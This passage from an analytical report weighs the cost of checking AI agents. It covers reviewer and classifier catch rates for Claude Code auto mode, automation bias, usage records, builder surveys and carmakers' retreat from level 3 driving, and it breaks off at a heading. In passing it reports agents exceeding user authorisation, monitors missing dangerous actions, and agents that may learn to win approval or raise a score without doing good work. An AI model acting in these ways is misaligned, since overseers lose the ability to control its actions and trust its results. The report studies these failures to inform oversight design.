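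### What the classifier blocks by mistake

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the trial. This makes the catch rates harder to interpret, because a checker that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate, they stopped dangerous commands four or five times as often as harmless ones overall, but less than twice as often late in a session.

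Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives false-block rates for an earlier, two-stage version of the classifier. A fast filter flagged anything suspicious, and would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions by itself. A slower stage then reasoned about the flagged actions, which cut the false-block rate to 0.4% on 10,000 actions from the company's own use. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

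These 52 cases are a better test of independence than the trial, because the agents made the mistakes themselves. The classifier is a Claude model judging a Claude agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier to keep them from leading it to a bad decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

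The classifier did far worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on 253 actions and found that 81% of the dangerous ones got through, partly because the classifier did not examine some kinds of action at all. It blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload and do not think the results conflict. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the paper was published in April 2026. In later tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

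### The catch rates in the evidence rule

For a target of one harmful action in 10,000, the 3/*p* rule requires 30,000 error-free actions. A reviewer who catches a fraction *d* of harmful actions reduces that number to 30,000 × (1 − *d*).

| Reviewer and test | Measured by | Catch rate | Checked actions needed from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | | 0% | 30,000 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | Anthropic | 5% | 28,500 |
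| All testers | Anthropic | 13.6% | 26,000 |
| Classifier, ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 19% | 24,300 |
| Classifier, real cases | Anthropic | 83% | 5,100 |
| Classifier, the trial's planted commands | Anthropic | 89% | 3,300 |

Approval at the testers' rate thus saves the firm only about an eighth of the testing. The classifier saves almost nine tenths, provided its catch rate holds in use and errors are independent. If a firm assumed a catch rate of 89% but its classifier caught only 19% of the agent's actual errors, more than seven times as much harm would get through as the firm had calculated.

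A low catch rate also changes which option a firm should choose. Suppose the clerk who approves invoices has a catch rate no better than the testers'. A firm that bears all losses would then pay an average of £18.28 per invoice with a £1 review, so it should give the work to a person for £12 instead. A firm that bears 30% of losses would save only 82p in losses from the £1 review, so it should drop the review and let the agent pay invoices without approval. Approving invoices is a different task from approving commands, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice depends on the catch rate.

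### Reviewers who check the work

People who examine finished work do better than people who click through prompts, though by less than one might hope. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Of the 71 such defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

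Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so carelessness does not explain most of these failures. But in 23 cases they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but first had to think that refunds might go wrong. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

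Participants also took longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although the longer figure includes the time to make the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so a firm that wants the higher rate may have to pay for expensive reviewers.

One proposal for reducing the work of review is to have programmers read short assertions instead of the whole program. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result, for example that a list is in order. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions written by AI models. They judged 74% of the correct ones accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence.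 As a review, that is a catch rate of 49% and a false-block rate of 26%. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, but the experiment tested how well people judge assertions, not how well models write them. The result is a warning for design for assurability, because short evidence is not necessarily easy to judge.

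### Advice that makes the reviewer worse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how well any product works.

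*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. A firm therefore cannot estimate a clerk's catch rate from how well the clerk judges invoices without the agent, because the agent's recommendation changes the clerk's judgement.

The same review reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. If this holds for agents, approval is weakest where checking is expensive. A firm might let its agent pay for delivered goods without approval but require a clerk to approve the consultant's invoice, because the invoice costs more to check. The clerk might catch very little, and the lower autonomy setting would then protect the firm less than it supposed.

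### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Good agents err rarely, which makes their errors harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues showed to programmers were wrong, whereas a useful invoice agent might err once in 1,000 payments. Experiments with many errors therefore probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in a good agent's work.

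Pooling several people's judgements usually lowered the miss rate, but not in one condition where targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them. A majority vote makes misses more common when each person is more likely to miss an error than to catch it. If three people each miss 40% of errors independently, the majority misses 35%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses 65%. A firm could instead block a payment when any of the three objects. Only 22% of errors would then get through at the 60% miss rate, but if each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of good payments, the firm would hold up 14% of them.

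Sending a person more actions to review can reduce safety, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats human attention as a limited resource that each request uses up. The trial's figures show how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and a person reviews them all, catching 17% of harmful actions in the first half and 5% in the second, or 11% overall. If a filter instead sends the person only 20 actions, including nine tenths of the harmful ones, and the person still catches 17% of those, they catch about 15% of all harmful actions. This improvement depends on a good filter and on the number of prompts being what lowers the catch rate. People may also disagree about what the filter should send, since reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions by risk reached only moderate agreement.

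Loss of skill may last longer than fatigue, which passes within a day. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss in 1983 as an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recounts her idea that the more a system does, the less its operators practise the task and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A one-hour experiment cannot measure this decline. If Bainbridge was right, a clerk who has approved the agent's payments for three years will catch fewer errors than one who paid invoices by hand until last month.

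### An experiment in which approval helped

People did much better at supervising an everyday assistant. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry who oversaw a simulated agent as it handled email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 attempted actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

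Several features of the experiment probably helped participants catch excessive actions. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words and named the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants could compare it with the task without technical knowledge. There were only 18 prompts, too few to tire anyone much. Seven of the 18 actions were excessive, so participants often had reason to refuse. Yan did not vary these features separately, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The catch rate also depended heavily on the action. Participants stopped 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport, which many may have thought helpful.

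A second group saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all 7 excessive ones, and blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. Fewer prompts therefore did not lead people to block a larger share of them, though fatigue had little time to develop in either group.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Every attempt to read private data was excessive, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any acceptable ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control. Runtime approval let participants decide case by case, but an advance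 restriction would have protected them better.

Feedback can also improve review. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had really performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. One participant recalled suspecting a trap, and practice may account for part of the gain. Any extra alertness might fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people.

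### The case for building around the reviewer

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi reply, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that human oversight fails largely because developers design it badly. Agents quickly produce long records of their activity, and interfaces leave the user to find what matters. That user must also pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan and judge each request as an expert. Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to give these human needs the same priority as the agent's capability. They also warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents trained on their approval may learn to make requests that are easy to approve instead of doing work that deserves approval.

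They suggest that software could group related actions so that a person reviews them together, leave checks that need no judgement to machines, and ask reviewers at important moments what assumption their approval rests on. Employers would add breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Nobody who gains from an approval would be allowed to give it. Planted errors would show when a reviewer's attention had slipped, although Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

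A better interface may not be enough to help people catch more of an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent after finding that users missed small but important errors in its long activity log. The new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. The result is compatible with the view of Mitchell and her co-authors, who expect better tools to fall short without changes at work. But they list remedies without testing them together, so we don't know how much the full set would raise the catch rate.

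Breaks, rotation and practice also add to the cost of assurance because they take paid time, but they could still be worth buying. If they raised the price of reviewing an invoice from £1 to £3 and the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%, the average cost per invoice to a firm that bears every loss would fall from £18.28 to £11, just below the £12 for a person. A firm that bears 30% of losses would pay £5.40, less than the £6 it pays when the agent works unreviewed. Both margins are thin. The first firm would give the work back to a person if the better review cost more than £4, and the second would let the agent pay invoices without review if it cost more than £3.60.

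## Usage records and surveys of deployed agents

Ordinary users of Claude Code can choose how closely to supervise the agent, unlike the testers in Anthropic's trial, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Users can approve each action, write rules that allow some kinds of action, leave approval to the classifier in auto mode, or switch the checks off, and Anthropic records what they choose. If the cost of assurance influences how much autonomy people grant, these choices should change with the cost and quality of the available checks.

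### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the program asked for approval by default and auto mode did not yet exist. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

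Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust, and says that some users may also have taken time to change the default setting. The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that much may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and many who were disappointed with it had probably stopped using it.

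Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and so has little reason to interrupt, but a user who has turned off the approval prompts has to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Watching takes less attention per action, but it often catches a mistake only after the agent has made it. For example, a clerk watching the invoice agent's log could stop the agent after its first wrong payment, which a clerk approving each payment could have prevented.

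Watching an agent is therefore adequate only where mistakes are easy to undo. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code and can test a new version before they release it. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic thinks people may be slower to trust agents in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work can take considerable effort. The descriptive claim predicts this pattern, but Anthropic offers it only as a conjecture.

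The interruption rate is a poor measure of vigilance. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing information or a correction, and in 17%, the user interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance.

The same study measured how long Claude worked in each turn. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, because the rise was smooth and each new model should have produced a jump. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and the published curve is a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes. The longest turns became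 somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because new users had doubled the user base by mid-February and people had returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

Better models probably explain part of the change within Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

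Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model can safely run. When an agent succeeds only half the time, its user also has to work out which results are good, so the effort of assurance may explain some of the overhang.

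### When approval takes too long

People supervised agents built by Anthropic's customers less closely on complex tasks than on simple ones. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, the burden of review leads to more autonomy here, as it does in the invoice model, where the firm that bears 30% of losses drops a £4 review. Anthropic's other possible explanation is that complex tasks come more often from experienced users, who supervise less.

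*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the company's employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' activity visible and by monitoring it, which the paper calls "meta-work". Few firms use agents as heavily as Anthropic, but the figure gives an idea of what full human checking costs, in this case half of a non-technical employee's salary. The staff evidently found cheaper oversight instead of limiting the agents to what they could read.

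### Approved commands, rejected plans

According to Anthropic, by August 2026 users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users are willing to refuse when they can judge what they are being asked to approve.

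The 39% may include safe plans that users rejected for being too slow or too ambitious, so it is not a catch rate. Users may also read plans more carefully because a plan is easier to follow than a shell command and a bad one wastes their own time. Reviewing a plan also takes less work per action, since one plan covers many actions. A firm could similarly have its clerk approve the invoice agent's plan for the month, including how it will treat disputed invoices, but the clerk would still not catch a forged invoice that arrived after approval.

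By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic counts 5% whose rules allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, allowing any program written in a language such as Python. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A manager who saw that such a user had chosen manual approval would greatly overestimate how much the user checked.

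A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed altogether. In Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode* recommends this only in isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can do little damage. Users who followed this advice restricted the agent's operating domain instead of checking its actions. The others came closer to unverified deployment, though they may have tested the finished code. Anthropic's figures do not show how many users were in each group.

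### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An action counted as seriously harmful if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, on which deleting rows from a live database scores 7. The rate was also higher for manually approved sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

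Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged, so these figures are not rates of harm in ordinary use. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

A difference in flagging rates could reverse the comparison. Suppose the monitoring flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them containing serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them containing serious harm. Auto mode would then do more harm per session, as it would whenever the monitoring flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic does not report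 the flagging rates.

Users also chose which mode to work in. The documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have touched live systems more often, where mistakes do more damage. The model that graded the sessions could also be biased. If it rates danger the same way as auto mode's classifier, it will tend to miss the harmful actions that the classifier allowed. Both effects would bias the comparison against manual approval. The controlled trial is better evidence that the classifier catches more, because people and the classifier reviewed the same commands. The advantage of the flagged sessions is that they contain actions agents took in real work.

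### A better check and a new default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a preview that users had to turn on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between frequent approvals and none that added a little computing and delay, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. Within seven months it was the standard setting.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
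|---|---|
| March | Optional preview |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans; optional for enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through the API or cloud platforms |
| By 28 September | Default for interactive terminal and code editor sessions on every plan |
| Late October | Planned default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

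The September date comes from Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, who described the software version that made the change.

This sequence is a natural test of the descriptive claim that autonomy rises when an automatic check becomes cheaper or better. Autonomy did rise, at least in the default setting, and Anthropic gave this reason at the time. It had spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and it published the results with the announcement. On the same day, it stopped charging most users for the classifier, which also made the check cheaper.

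Anthropic raised autonomy only once it had a check to replace the user's approval, which suggests that it considered some assurance necessary. Better models could also explain the increase. Anthropic said that auto mode made models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to leave running. But if capability were the only reason, Anthropic could have made the existing option to bypass the checks the default.

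Anthropic may have wanted the change for commercial reasons, since a company that sells an agent's work benefits when the agent stops less often, whether or not the work is safer. Anthropic reports that teams and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more batches of code changes, although keen adopters might have increased their output anyway. But the commercial motive existed before March, so the arrival of the classifier explains the timing better.

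Anthropic may also have been reacting to the low value of human approval. If users approve almost everything, they are interrupted many times for each error they stop, and a developer might remove the prompts even if the automatic check were mediocre. That would still be a decision about assurance, but it would have depended more on the share of errors that human approval caught than on the cost of the automatic check.

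The new default raised autonomy for only some users. It clearly rose for careful users who used to read every prompt. But auto mode suspends rules that allow almost any command, so for users who had such rules, the classifier now examines actions that used to go through unchecked. Users who switch to auto mode from bypassing the checks also gain a check. So although the standard autonomy level rose, the amount that agents do without any check could rise or fall overall.

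Anthropic said enterprise customers got auto mode later because their administrators needed time to review it. A firm with valuable systems bears more of the loss from an error than a hobbyist does, so the delay is consistent with the economic model. But it is also consistent with the ordinary practice of giving large customers notice, and it lasted only weeks. During those weeks, enterprise and other customers could use the same models and classifier but had different defaults. Comparing their sessions would show how much of any increase in autonomy came from the default.

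Anthropic advises keeping human review for high-stakes work, including changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Both concern about assurance cost and general caution would lead to this advice, so it is weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Customers who changed their minds

The customer accounts in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describe individual choices in more detail. Anthropic published them to promote auto mode, so they come from satisfied customers, but some of the details are useful.

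Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, disliked approving every prompt, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to skip approval entirely. Before auto mode came out, the engineer Kai Zhou had started building a check in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. He abandoned the project when auto mode arrived and now uses auto mode for all his coding. This case is close to what the descriptive claim requires, because engineers already wanted more autonomy for the AI and the company allowed it only with a check.

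Nuro also leaves agents running overnight when they can use a score to measure whether their work is improving. One started at 10 p.m. and by 5 a.m. had produced three sets of code changes for review. Zhou's team runs agents this way to improve the metrics by which it judges its driving software, and another team does so to reduce a program's memory use. Both tasks can be checked automatically with little effort. An agent can still learn to improve the score without improving the software, so the human review in the morning remains useful.

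The same customers still require human approval for other work. Zhou reads the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, Chad Kunsman checks each action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure, and said he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. They seem to be thinking about consequences and their own responsibility for what goes out in their name, and none of them mentions a message being harder to check than code.

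### What builders of agents report

Some makers of coding tools publish usage records, but for most agents the main evidence comes from surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, concentrating on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. They gathered the data between April and November 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. Every survey question was optional, and the number of answers varies widely between questions.

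| Question about deployed agents | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | 60 | At most ten for 68%; fewer than five for 47% |
| How do you evaluate its output? (several answers allowed) | 31 | 74% use people, 52% an AI judge, 42% fixed rules |
| How long may it take to respond? | 53 | Minutes or longer for 66% |

The respondents were not a random sample, because many came from the researchers' professional networks and events. Even with a random sample, 31 answers would mean that the true share using human evaluation could plausibly be from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues regard the findings as evidence about how builders think, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

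Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave their agents a predefined sequence of tasks. One agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. It has discretion only within each step. Teams also confined agents to reading data, tested the agents' changes in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), or had agents suggest actions for an engineer to carry out. Pan and colleagues conclude that these organisations limit autonomy because they are deliberately giving up capability for control.

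Reliability was the builders' main concern, which supports the simplest rival explanation, that they limit agents because agents make mistakes. The teams said they limited the number of steps because of problem complexity, unpredictable planning and delay. But they also found reliability difficult to establish. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a set of test tasks with known answers, and some of those that built one spent months collecting and labelling data. Several relied on expert review because their tests did not cover enough cases. An error by the insurance agent may become apparent through a financial loss or a delayed approval, long after the decision.

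One team let its agent explore freely on work that was unusually easy to verify. The agent maintained infrastructure in a sandbox, where automated tests had to pass before any change went live. This fits the descriptive claim, but one case is only suggestive, and the agent may also have been better at this kind of task.

The survey gives less support to regulation as an explanation. About 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But the respondents were engineers, and a firm's lawyers might have ranked the problems differently. Some interviewees also said existing security and compliance requirements had limited what their agents could do.

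Many of these deployments could also wait for a person without much trouble. Most could take minutes to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background. If a team loses nothing by waiting, human approval takes only the reviewer's time, so it is more attractive to that team than to a programmer who has to sit and answer prompts. This may partly explain why the agents in the survey stopped so often while Claude Code's experienced users let it run.

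### High autonomy with little published evidence

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics, including testing and containment, for each of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index. Information was missing in 135 of the 240 cases, and the gaps were larger for the kinds of agent that typically run with more autonomy. One might expect the opposite if developers needed more evidence to offer more autonomy.

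| Type of agent | Number in the index | Typical autonomy | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 for turn-based assistants | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 and 5 | 60% |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | Levels 3 to 5 once deployed | 66% |

This is evidence against the claim that developers must publish proof of safety before they offer high autonomy. It is weaker evidence about whether they have such proof, because a vendor may show its tests to customers in private. The groups also differ in who makes the products. The large AI companies that publish the most about safety make several of the chat applications, while many enterprise vendors build on other companies' models. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

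Enterprise vendors often leave customers to decide how much autonomy an agent gets and to do the work of assurance. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval by default when a business sets up an agent, but agents triggered by a change in the data can run without approval. The business knows what the agent will do but cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. Neither can easily produce the whole safety case, and each might reasonably hope the other has done the expensive part of it.

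Some developers required user approval only for certain actions. Three of the agents required confirmation for operations such as changing files or running commands, and four browser agents stopped only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty agents had a documented way for the user to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had no documented stop option. Experienced Claude Code users replaced approval with watching, but users can't do that if they have no way to stop the agent.

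### Checking as the bottleneck in science

Scientists provide a useful comparison because their work is often harder to check than code. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of the time saved verifying AI output, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week.

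Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as other research tasks become faster, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google DeepMind researchers interviewed for the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also considered how to validate the large number of ideas they expect AI to generate. A backlog is a form of assurance cost, but it does not show that scientists restrict what AI may do. They may let it produce as many hypotheses as it can and ration the experiments. AI would then have high autonomy in generating hypotheses, which takes few resources, while people would control the experiments, which take more.

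Some scientists may also use output that they have not checked. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes a "verification debt" that builds up when researchers carry AI contributions into later claims without adequate scrutiny. While a hypothesis waiting to be checked delays science, publishing an unchecked calculation can mislead the people who build on it, and they bear much of the loss.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Such requests presumably take more work to check, so the academics did not respond to the extra work by checking less. They may have expected more errors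 in difficult work or cared more about getting it right. The messages don't show any checking done outside the conversation, such as repeating a calculation by hand.

### What people say and what they do

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of builders evaluated output with people, and in Anthropic's usage records, 73% of the actions of customers' agents appeared to have a person involved. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, since the first figure counts builders and the second counts single actions. A builder who has experts examine a sample of output each week would count fully in the first but hardly at all in the second.

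Both figures also measure only whether someone was there to check, not how well they checked. Claude Code's manual mode would count as human oversight in either study, although its users approve 97% of prompts and many have written rules that let them skip most prompts. A firm that reports having a person in the loop may have a reviewer who catches half of the agent's errors, or one who catches almost none.

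People cannot always accurately report their own influence either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that data analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time, yet more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Surveys that ask how much people supervise their agents would be more informative if firms also planted errors and reported how many their reviewers stopped.

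## Deployment decisions in cars, medicine and AI laboratories

Carmakers, a state regulator and two AI laboratories have recently made public decisions about how far to trust a system, and most gave a reason at the time. Such cases are few, and companies choose what to disclose. But unlike survey answers, the reasons given concern particular decisions, so we can compare them with what each decision-maker stood to gain or lose.

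### What each driving level requires

Three of SAE International's driving levels matter here, and a carmaker has to prove something different at each.

| Level | The person's job | What the carmaker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watches the road and corrects the car | Drivers pay attention and can correct its mistakes in time |
| 3 | May look away, but takes over on request | The car drives safely unwatched in its domain and asks for help early enough, and drivers respond in time |
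| 4 | None within the domain | The car drives safely in its domain and can reach a safe stop without help |

Carmakers also use the labels "level 2+" and "level 2++" for more capable level 2 systems, but the driver still has to supervise them.

The step from level 2 to level 3 is large because at level 3 nobody is watching when something goes wrong. Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system, Drive Pilot, gave the driver ten seconds to take over, according to EVMagz. In that time, the car covers about 180 metres at 40 mph, the system's top speed in the United States, and about 360 metres at 81 mph. It has to drive that distance safely by itself, so it must recognise a problem well before reaching it.

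### Three carmakers step back from level 3

Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Ram, said in February 2025 that its level 3 system was ready for deployment, but never launched it. By August it had shelved the programme because of high costs, technological challenges and doubts about consumer demand, according to three unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). The company told reporters that the current market was "very limited" and that it would go ahead with the system when the market became more receptive, The Spokesman-Review reported.

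Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised 2026 S-Class and fitted a supervised system instead. Drive Pilot had worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware (TechSpot, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Mercedes thought the system was not worth continuing because of high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. But the company told WardsAuto that it was moving its engineers to a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and to a driverless level 4 system already on trial in Abu Dhabi.

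BMW dropped its Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series in 2026, after about two years. According to BMWBlog, the company said demand was too low to be profitable, and heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that it also cited limited customer benefit. The option cost €6,000 in Germany, while a newer level 2 system on another BMW cost €1,450, according to BMWBlog's check of the company's price configurator. At the launch, BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* said the system worked very reliably in the dark. But it worked only up to 60 km/h, and not in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in temperatures below 3°C.

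In these accounts, the companies blame demand and cost, and none mentions the cost of safety evidence. That cost can't be worked out from the €6,000 price either, because the option needed extra sensors. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) brings up liability, listing legal issues alongside high costs and low demand, but this is the outlet's explanation, not BMW's.

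### How weak demand can hide expensive evidence

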